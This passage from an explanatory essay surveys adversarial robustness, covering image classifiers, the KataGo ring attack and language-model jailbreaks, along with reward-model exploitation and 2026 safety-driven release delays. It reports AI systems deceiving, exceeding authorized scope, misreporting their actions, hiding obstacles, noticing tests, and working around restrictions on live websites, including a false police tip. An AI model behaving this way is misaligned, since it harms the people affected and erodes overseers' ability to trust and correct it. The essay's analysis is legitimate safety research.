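The evidence from real networks is stronger. Salvatore and colleagues compared 18 networks with different levels of robust accuracy. The more robust networks had perceptual manifolds with fewer dimensions, and random images were farther from those manifolds. The squared distance was about 600 for the manifolds with the fewest dimensions and fell toward zero for those with the most. Larger photographs showed the same pattern.

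| Network's robust accuracy | Dimensions of its perceptual manifolds | What the sampled images look like |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | About 3,060 | Static |
| 43.2% | From 1,397 (dog) to 3,016 (frog) | Nothing recognizable |
| 60.0% | 307 (dog) and 289 (horse) among the lowest | Some recognizable dogs and horses |
| 71.1% | 140 (horse), 133 (dog) and 80 (deer) among the lowest | Some recognizable horses, dogs and deer |

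Averaged over all ten categories, even the most robust networks had about 250 dimensions, still far more than the photographs.

The correlation is clear, but it doesn't establish the cause. Nobody had trained the 18 networks to have low-dimensional manifolds, so the lower dimension could be a side effect of whatever made them robust. It is still a hypothesis that a network can't be robust until its dimensions match those of human concepts. A direct test would train a network to have lower-dimensional manifolds without adversarial examples, then measure its robust accuracy.

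The comparison with people is also indirect. Salvatore and colleagues use photographs to represent everything people would recognize as a cat, but people also recognize cats in cartoons and through a rainy window. The true human figure is therefore probably higher than 10 or 20, though it seems unlikely to approach 3,060.

Ren, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric origin of adversarial vulnerability in deep learning*, tried a related approach. They trained a network one layer at a time, controlling at each layer the distance between images of different categories relative to the distance between images of the same category. Their networks resisted attacks better than ordinary ones. But the main experiments used handwritten digits and small grayscale photographs, and the attacks were random noise and the single-step method from 2014. Tsipras and colleagues point out that many earlier defenses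 looked effective until someone tested them properly, so this one needs a harder test.

### What scale can and can't do

The most successful defense so far is adversarial training, a more thorough version of what Goodfellow and colleagues did with digits. Before each update, the training program attacks the current network and then trains it on the altered images. In symbols, it looks for the parameters θ that minimize:

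average over images of [the largest L(x + δ, y; θ) for any allowed δ]

L is the loss. Adversarial training has to repeat the attack whenever the network changes. With the usual ten attack steps per image, each update takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

By 2023 the best RobustBench classifier for CIFAR-10, a set of thumbnail photographs, had a robust accuracy of 71.07 percent. Bartoldson and colleagues used a larger network and hundreds of millions of synthetic images to raise the record to 73.71 percent in 2024, a small gain for so much data. Their classifier was also the most robust of the 18 that Salvatore and colleagues studied in 2026.

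To find out how much scale could help, Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of different sizes on different amounts of data and fitted scaling laws like the Chinchilla formula. They added a term for the quality of the synthetic images, since poor images limit the benefit of more data. The fitted curves level off near 90 percent, however large the network and dataset are. Getting close to human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end chips.

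That is about 2,000 times the computing power used to train Grok 4. If the largest training runs kept growing five-fold a year, they would reach this level around 2030, but nobody would use that much computing power just to classify tiny images. The estimate applies only to current methods of adversarial training, and Bartoldson and colleagues conclude that progress will require better algorithms and network designs. Their own results support this conclusion, since better settings alone let them match the previous record with 20 percent less computing power for training.

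Ordinary scaling has also made vision models more resistant to some disturbances. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. They measured the attack success rate, the share of images that a model first classified correctly but got wrong after an alteration. On average, increasing training data tenfold lowered this rate by 3.2 percentage points, and increasing model size tenfold lowered it by 13.4.

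Larger models usually train on more data, so these figures partly count the same improvement twice. When Zimmerli and colleagues estimated both effects together, model size still accounted for 12.5 points, but data accounted for only half a point. The choice of images mattered too. The best model, DINOv2-G, was trained on 142 million carefully selected images and had an attack success rate of 10.3 percent. Models trained on about 155 times as much data did slightly worse.

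These alterations differed from the ones on RobustBench in that many were easy to see, such as changed colors or a pattern of shapes laid over the picture, and none was designed by examining the model under test. The results are therefore better evidence about brittleness than about the worst case. A large model may be much better at recognizing a partly covered fox and still fail when an attacker can calculate exactly which pixels to change.

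People identified the visibly altered images more accurately than the models did. Six volunteers got over 93 percent right at every level of difficulty, while the best models got about 87 percent right at the hardest level. Training a model on one kind of overlay helped it with overlays of other shapes, but not with overlays in new colors.

### People can be fooled too

Human vision is less reliable on these tests than people tend to assume. Bartoldson and colleagues showed the 2,629 altered images that had fooled their record-setting classifier to three members of their own team, who often got them wrong too. Even if people correctly labeled every image the classifier got right, their average score would be only about 90 percent, close to the predicted limit for machines.

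The attacks had sometimes changed what people saw in the pictures. One horse, for example, no longer looked like a horse. Bartoldson and colleagues judged 727 of the images invalid because the original label no longer fitted. Some had become too vague to identify, and others clearly appeared to show something else. Without the invalid images, the classifier's robust accuracy rises to 79.5 percent and the human score to 96.5 percent. Part of the shortfall from 100 percent therefore comes from a fault in the test, but the classifier still scores 17 points below people.

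A study of three colleagues can give only a rough estimate, but other research also finds that people are vulnerable. Bartoldson and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment by Gamaleldin Elsayed and others, in which images designed to fool ordinary networks also fooled people who had limited time to look. In 2023 Guy Gaziv and others used robust networks to create images that could mislead people even without time pressure.

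Experiments show that adversarial examples can fool people too, which weakens the argument that a system fooled by them can't really understand what it sees. Someone could still argue that machines are fooled far too easily, which is true of the networks tested so far. But that is a difference of degree rather than kind, and it leaves open how much robustness general intelligence needs.

The comparison may also make people seem harder to fool than they are. An attacker can calculate how each pixel affects a network's answer, but nobody can do that for a human brain. All these images were designed to fool machines, so they don't show how well people would do against images designed to fool humans.

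### Whether thinking longer helps

Reasoning models might resist some adversarial examples by thinking longer, much as people recover from some illusions by taking a second look. Wojciech Zaremba and others found in 2025 that longer reasoning made language models more resistant to many text attacks but helped much less with images. On one set of altered images, attacks on OpenAI's o1 succeeded 46 percent of the time, and the largest amount of reasoning lowered this only to 39 percent.

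McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Get Rich or Die Scaling*, suggest that extra reasoning helps only if the model already sees the altered image fairly well. They tested models with low, medium and high robustness, and added a prompt instruction telling each one to resist the attack. Their measure of the attacker's difficulty rose from 12.4 to 21.1 for the most robust model. It barely changed for the middle one, and the least robust model became easier to attack.

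In another experiment, they gave a reasoning model a more robust vision component and showed it an altered photograph of a weevil, a beetle with a long snout. The improved model's reasoning mentioned the snout 28 times. The original model's reasoning mentioned it four times but concluded that there was no snout, and the model gave the wrong answer. This fits the results of *Humanity's First Exam*, where more reasoning did little to help models that had misread a picture. Computing power at run time can therefore add to the robustness that training provides, but it doesn't replace that training.

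### Superhuman Go programs with a blind spot

Classifiers may be fragile because they aren't good enough at their task, and they may become more robust as they improve. The board game Go is a good test of this idea because the best programs have been far stronger than any person for years.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), by Tony Wang and colleagues, describes an attack on KataGo, the strongest program with public code for the board game Go. They trained a second program to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. This attacking program had access to the KataGo network's evaluation of any position, but not to the network's parameters. It learned to win 97 percent of its games against one strong version of KataGo, even though amateurs could beat the attacking program.

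The attacking program gets KataGo to form a ring of stones and then surrounds the ring. KataGo misjudges the danger and loses the whole group. More search doesn't reliably prevent this, since the attack can work even when KataGo does ten million steps of search per move. A Go expert on the research team learned the attack and beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

People who understand the trick can easily teach a beginner to avoid it, so the weakness should be easy to fix. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three ways of fixing it.

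KataGo's developers had already tried the first defense, including positions with these rings in its training. The improved KataGo never lost to the original attacker. But when Tseng and colleagues trained the attacker against the improved version, the attacker won 92 percent of games, using 8 percent as much computing power as the defense had. They also found an unrelated trick, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and can't legally take one back. The developers then added examples of the newer attacks to the training, but another version of the ring attack still won 56 percent of games, even when KataGo used a great deal of search.

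Tseng and colleagues then ran a nine-round arms race, in which KataGo learned to beat the latest attacker and the attacker looked for a new weakness. The final KataGo was good at beating every attacker it had trained against, but a newly trained one still beat it in up to 90 percent of games, using about a quarter as much computing power. Another attacker, which started without having seen any of the intermediate rounds, won 81 percent of games when KataGo searched a moderate amount, with less than 5 percent of the computing power. It won only 4 percent when KataGo searched eight times as much, so the arms race had made attacks harder.

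For the third defense, the researchers replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a transformer, in case convolution was causing the blind spot. Convolution processes small areas of the board, which might make a large ring hard to recognize. The new program played at the level of top professionals, but it lost 78 percent of its games against an attacker trained to beat it. It even lost a few games to the original attacker, which had never played against a transformer.

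The theories about image classifiers don't explain this failure well. The ring is in plain view, not hidden in faint changes to the board. Accuracy and robustness also shouldn't conflict, because a player who avoids the trap plays better Go. The weakness looks more like ordinary brittleness, except that an opponent deliberately creates the unfamiliar situation. Tseng and colleagues suspect the cause is self-play, in which a program practices against copies of itself, because a copy with the same blind spot never exploits it.

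Their results leave open whether a robust Go program is possible. Defending against any one attack took little computing power, so a program that trained against enough different attacks might eventually have no weaknesses left. But finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to defend against them. Tseng and colleagues suggest faster ways of finding attacks, a greater variety of opponents, or a program that keeps learning while someone attacks it. Sutton would presumably favor the last.

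KataGo shows that a system can be superhuman at a task without being robust. This also matters for alignment, because greater skill won't necessarily make a system harder to exploit.

### Why language models are harder to defend

Image classifiers and Go programs at least have clear rules for what an attacker may do and what counts as success. Rando, Zhang and colleagues argue in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that language models usually have neither. An attacker can write anything, and people may disagree about whether the model's answer is harmful. Researchers often use another language model to judge the answers, but that model can make mistakes or be vulnerable to attack itself.

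Determined attackers still defeat published defenses, some of which looked stronger in their first tests than they were. Rando and colleagues point out that a decade of research hasn't solved even the precisely defined problem of defending against small changes to images. They see little hope of solving the vaguer problem of attacks on language models until researchers can make progress on precisely defined ones. They also want more of the research on language models to focus on narrow questions with measurable answers.

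On a more hopeful view, defending a language model is in one respect simpler than defending an image classifier. The classifier has to classify every altered image correctly, whereas a language model's developer may only need to prevent certain behavior, whatever the context. A combination of imperfect safeguards might do that often enough for practical purposes, even if the model alone would sometimes fail.

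## Whether unsolved safety problems hold back general AI

Safeguards that usually work may be enough for a chatbot, but a system that manages a company's money or trains its own successor needs more reliable ones. The lack of them could delay AGI in three ways. The system might be too unreliable to do the work. It might work well, but its developer or a government might block its use. The models that developers use to train and check it might also fail, because a capable system can exploit them.

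Under most of the definitions discussed earlier, unreliability is the only safety problem that affects whether a system counts as an AGI. A system is no less general because its developer keeps it in the laboratory, and a system that has learned to deceive its trainers may still be very capable.

### Jobs that attract attackers

To decide whether a vulnerable system is worth using, a business can compare what it saves with what attacks would cost. The system is worth using if:

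s > q × d

Here s is the saving per job, q is the chance that an attacker hijacks the job, and d is the damage if that happens. Suppose an AI assistant saves $5 for every email it handles, and one email in 100,000 hijacks it. If each hijacking costs $100,000, the expected loss is $1 per email, so the assistant is worth using. At $1 million per hijacking, the expected loss rises to $10, which is more than the assistant saves. Vulnerability to hijacking therefore rules out the riskiest jobs first, and AI can still do the safer ones.

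The chance of a successful attack can change, though, because someone who finds wording that works will send it again. A system that was safe last month could fail hundreds of times today. Limiting the damage from attacks is often easier than preventing them. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, describes a hypothetical self-driving car that earns 1 point in training for reaching its destination, 3 for circling the block whenever it sees certain stickers on road signs, and −10 for crashing. An attacker with stickers can waste the passengers' time, but the stickers don't raise the reward for crashing.

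People can be manipulated too. FAR.AI mentions cult members who have lost their possessions, their freedom and sometimes their lives. Businesses therefore limit the damage that people can do, for example by requiring two signatures on large payments. With similar precautions, a system that attackers can fool could still do a great deal of paid work.

### A judge that the model can fool

FAR.AI worries more about attacks that arise inside the training process. It starts from the premise that current machine learning systems are exploitable by default. In 2023 its researchers knew of no system performing a difficult task that had withstood a well-funded attack, and KataGo's defeats had just shown that superhuman skill alone doesn't make a system secure. Most software has flaws too, but its security has improved so much that few attackers can remotely take over a major operating system, whereas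 fooling an AI model is often very easy.

Developers use such models to train other models. People can't mark millions of answers, so they compare a smaller number, and a helper known as a reward model learns to predict which answers they would prefer. The main model then practices getting high scores from the helper. Each score has two parts:

score = true quality + helper's error

Training raises an answer's total score, whether the gain comes from quality or error. If quality and error follow independent bell curves of the same width, then when an answer scores 4 points above average, on average 2 of those points come from quality and 2 from error. That would be tolerable, but a vulnerable helper makes enormous errors on a few strange answers. If good answers score 5 points above average and some string of gibberish scores 50, enough training may produce the gibberish.

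When the main model looks for the answer with the highest score, it carries out the same kind of search as an attacker, even without any hostile intention. FAR.AI points out that real reward models overrate gibberish, which is why developers penalize the main model for drifting too far from its original way of writing.

The danger is smaller when the helper only inspects a finished model, because the model doesn't get to practice against it. But FAR.AI expected companies to be reluctant to give up an expensive model over one failed inspection. They would adjust the training and try again. If an unsafe model has a 10 percent chance of passing each time, and the attempts are independent, the chance that it passes at least once in five attempts is:

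1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41 percent

Training a model with a judge it can exploit can hold back capability as well as safety. A computer can check a proof, but a developer training a model in business strategy has to rely on a judge's opinion, and a model that learns to impress the judge may not learn much strategy. That would slow progress toward AGI in many of the same areas where good data is scarce. In other areas, a model could become excellent at its work while also learning to hide how it got its results. That failure wouldn't delay AGI, but it would make AGI more dangerous.

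FAR.AI acknowledges some weaknesses in this argument. Most adversarial examples look like plain incompetence, which suggests that vulnerable systems are still far from posing a grave danger. Researchers have also studied them mainly in settings unlike the training of advanced AI. Finally, an aligned system that outsiders can exploit might be able to repair itself.

### What FAR.AI expected in 2023

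FAR.AI also estimated when researchers would solve the problem and compared that date with the arrival of transformative AI, on which a large part of the world economy would depend. Its low bar for success was that nobody could practically exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe, though an attacker might still trick an AI into giving up 10 percent more in a trade.

| When robustness arrives | Probability | Main reason |
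|---|---|---|
| Before transformative AI | 20% | A breakthrough, or steady progress if transformative AI is decades away |
| After transformative AI | 45% | Much more money for defense, and AI that helps with the research |
| Never | 35% | Attackers keep improving as fast as defenders |

These are subjective estimates from March 2023, shortly before OpenAI released GPT-4. FAR.AI based some of its hope for a late solution on the history of cryptography. For decades, codebreakers defeated every new cipher, and in 1999 they broke the standard that the United States had introduced in 1975. But its 2001 replacement had withstood more than twenty years of scrutiny when FAR.AI wrote.

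In two of the three cases, which together have an 80 percent probability, transformative AI arrives while attackers can still exploit it. So even researchers who took the problem very seriously didn't expect it to stop powerful AI. Their estimate is evidence against the claim that robustness has to come first in practice, although their argument is a good reason to want it to. AGI might also arrive some time before it transforms the economy, which would leave even less time for a solution.

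Later evidence makes an early solution look even less likely. All three KataGo defenses that Tseng and colleagues tested in 2024 failed against new attacks, while AI's general abilities have grown quickly. FAR.AI had written that anyone who expected transformative AI soon should doubt that researchers would solve robustness within the next decade.

### Whether alignment and capability share a root

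If alignment and AGI both depend on the same discovery, developers may never have to choose which to solve first. Sutskever raised this possibility in his 2025 interview with Patel. He said that a model's ability to learn human values and its ability to pursue them are both fragile, and asked whether both are cases of "unreliable generalization", which he also blames for models' odd mistakes.

Suppose developers train a model to be honest in thousands of conversations with customers. To be honest when it runs a laboratory by itself, the model has to generalize to a new setting, much as an image classifier does when it has to recognize a cow on a beach. If someone discovered how people generalize so well, the same method might make a model's values as dependable as its skills. In that case, a system that still lacked dependable values would probably also lack the general competence of an AGI.

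But good generalization doesn't determine which rule a model learns. Examples of honest behavior fit the rule "be honest", but they may fit "be honest when someone might check" equally well, as Marcus's even numbers fitted two rules for copying. A better learner that learned the rule about checking would only apply it more skillfully. Sutskever presented his idea as a series of questions and said nobody could answer them yet.

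In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained older Claude models in several ways and tested how they behaved in fictional dilemmas. When they trained a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas, its own misbehavior on the test fell to about zero. Training on stories of AIs behaving well also helped, as did training on documents about Anthropic's constitution, which states how Claude should act and why. Training directly on cases like the test improved scores on that test but not on separate audits.

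These experiments support Sutskever's description of the problem. Models that practiced on cases like the test learned something narrow, as a network does when it learns a shortcut, while models that practiced giving advice learned something that carried over. The experiments give less support to a shared solution, because the improvement came from choosing better training material, not from a better way of learning.

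Alignment does not appear to improve automatically with general ability. By December 2026 models had become much better at unfamiliar games and new mathematics, but that month Jack Lindsey, of Anthropic's interpretability team, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behavior only in narrow contexts. This is a summary judgment, not a measurement, but it comes from a team that studies what happens inside these models.

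Observers expected OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at handling tasks without human help, according to Gangwar (2026) in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. But Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* that it did worse than GPT-6 Astra in two safety evaluations, one of whether it stayed within the scope users had authorized and one of whether it reported its actions accurately. Capability can therefore improve from one version to the next while alignment gets worse.

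Sutskever could fairly reply that none of these models generalizes the way he has in mind, so they can't test his idea. But then developers who keep improving today's methods can't assume that making models more capable will solve alignment.

### The delays of 2026

OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but confirmed on September 28 that it wouldn't release the model. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond its instructions without checking back, as Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*.

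OpenAI had already slowed down in August over GPT-6 Astra's hacking abilities and a security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release. OpenAI also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until smaller runs had produced more evidence of alignment. It wrote that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

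On October 9, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during tests, including some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In July, for example, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, according to Fortune and The Business Times. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

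| Decision | What it stopped | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI slows GPT-6 Astra (August 7) | The release, and internal work that didn't meet stricter security rules | OpenAI released Astra on September 3 |
| OpenAI pauses reinforcement learning (announced August 18) | Training of the latest models intended for release | The pause lasted two weeks |
| OpenAI holds its largest planned reinforcement learning run (announced August 18) | One training run | OpenAI set a condition instead of a date |
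| OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra (September 28) | An October launch | GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November |
| Anthropic suspends live internet access (announced October 9) | Internal evaluations that used the live internet | Claude Fable 5.2 came out on November 9 |

Most of these were delays of weeks, or a month or two at most. Anthropic's suspension may not have delayed any release, though testing without the live internet could make it harder to predict how a model will behave on real websites. The new safeguards are affordable too. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing power of the work it monitors. If a company's computing power grew five-fold a year, as the largest training runs have, it would make up for that in:

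ln 1.2 ÷ ln 5 ≈ 0.11 years

That is about six weeks.

Progress in pre-training sped up in the same year. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analyzed figures OpenAI had published for 13 models. The loss on a fixed set of OpenAI's own code fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. But the August pause affected reinforcement learning, so these figures can't show how much the pause slowed progress.

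The release of GPT-6.2 Astra helps explain why the delays were short. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. It took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks, but in two tests it more often failed to mention obstacles such as a missing file. The model's system card, which Mowshowitz quotes, also describes more signs that the model knew when OpenAI was testing it. OpenAI could therefore resume releases without solving alignment, as long as the model met its current standard.

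Unsolved safety problems are most likely to hold back general AI at the largest training run. OpenAI made that run depend on evidence, and nobody knows how long it might take to gather enough evidence for a much more capable system. But competition makes a long voluntary pause harder to sustain. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that, only days before OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic had insisted that its own safety measures were good enough that it didn't need to slow down. If one company waits and its rivals don't, one of those rivals may build AGI just as soon.

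### Limits that rise with capability

Altman and Brockman want developers to agree on safety standards that become stricter as AI improves. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, they propose limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit. In *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, Faisal (2026) writes that the two would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control of the future.

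This argument puts safety before superintelligence, not before AGI. A limit on how far AI may exceed people would still allow a system with roughly human abilities, and Brockman already believes that OpenAI has built an AGI. Solving alignment wouldn't necessarily remove the limits. Altman and Brockman argue that people might be unable to control something vastly beyond their understanding, even if its makers had aligned it perfectly.

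Any such agreement needs a way to measure AI's abilities. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggests perplexity, which comes directly from the loss in pre-training:

perplexity = e^loss

A model that predicts text better has lower perplexity. Under one proposal, companies would agree not to go below a certain perplexity until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Pachocki published OpenAI's perplexity figures, although Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that they give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's progress.

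Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work on shared measures. He agrees that uncertainty about alignment is a reason for caution, and particularly wants to prevent AI from improving itself without human oversight. But he argues that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, that companies could easily game it, and that limiting it would push them to use more reinforcement learning.

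Kaplan's last objection is especially serious. Perplexity measures a model before reinforcement learning, so a company that had reached the limit could still use reinforcement learning to make its models more capable. In that stage, which OpenAI paused in August, a model practices against a reward model and can learn to exploit it. A limit based on perplexity alone could therefore encourage companies to do more of the training that worries safety researchers most.

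*People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary by the educational technologist Stephen Downes (2026) with the same title as OpenAI's essay, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That goes too far, since even a temporary limit could give researchers time to improve their safeguards. But a limit that companies can raise whenever they feel ready would do little, so someone else would have to judge whether the companies' safeguards were good enough.

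A year earlier, Sutskever had told Patel that a cap on the most powerful superintelligence would help, though he wasn't sure how to impose one. He also predicted that AI companies would become "much more paranoid" once AI began to feel powerful, and that fierce competitors would work together on safety. The August and September decisions and Kaplan's offer fit that prediction, but the companies have not agreed on a shared limit.

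Outsiders would need access to the companies to verify such an agreement. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to place independent evaluators inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessors. Governments could also impose binding limits on companies that don't volunteer. In August, US lawmakers were working on an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), a news report on Representative Ted Lieu's website. By December 4, members of Congress had made three major proposals to let the government block dangerous models, as Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet*, but none had become law.
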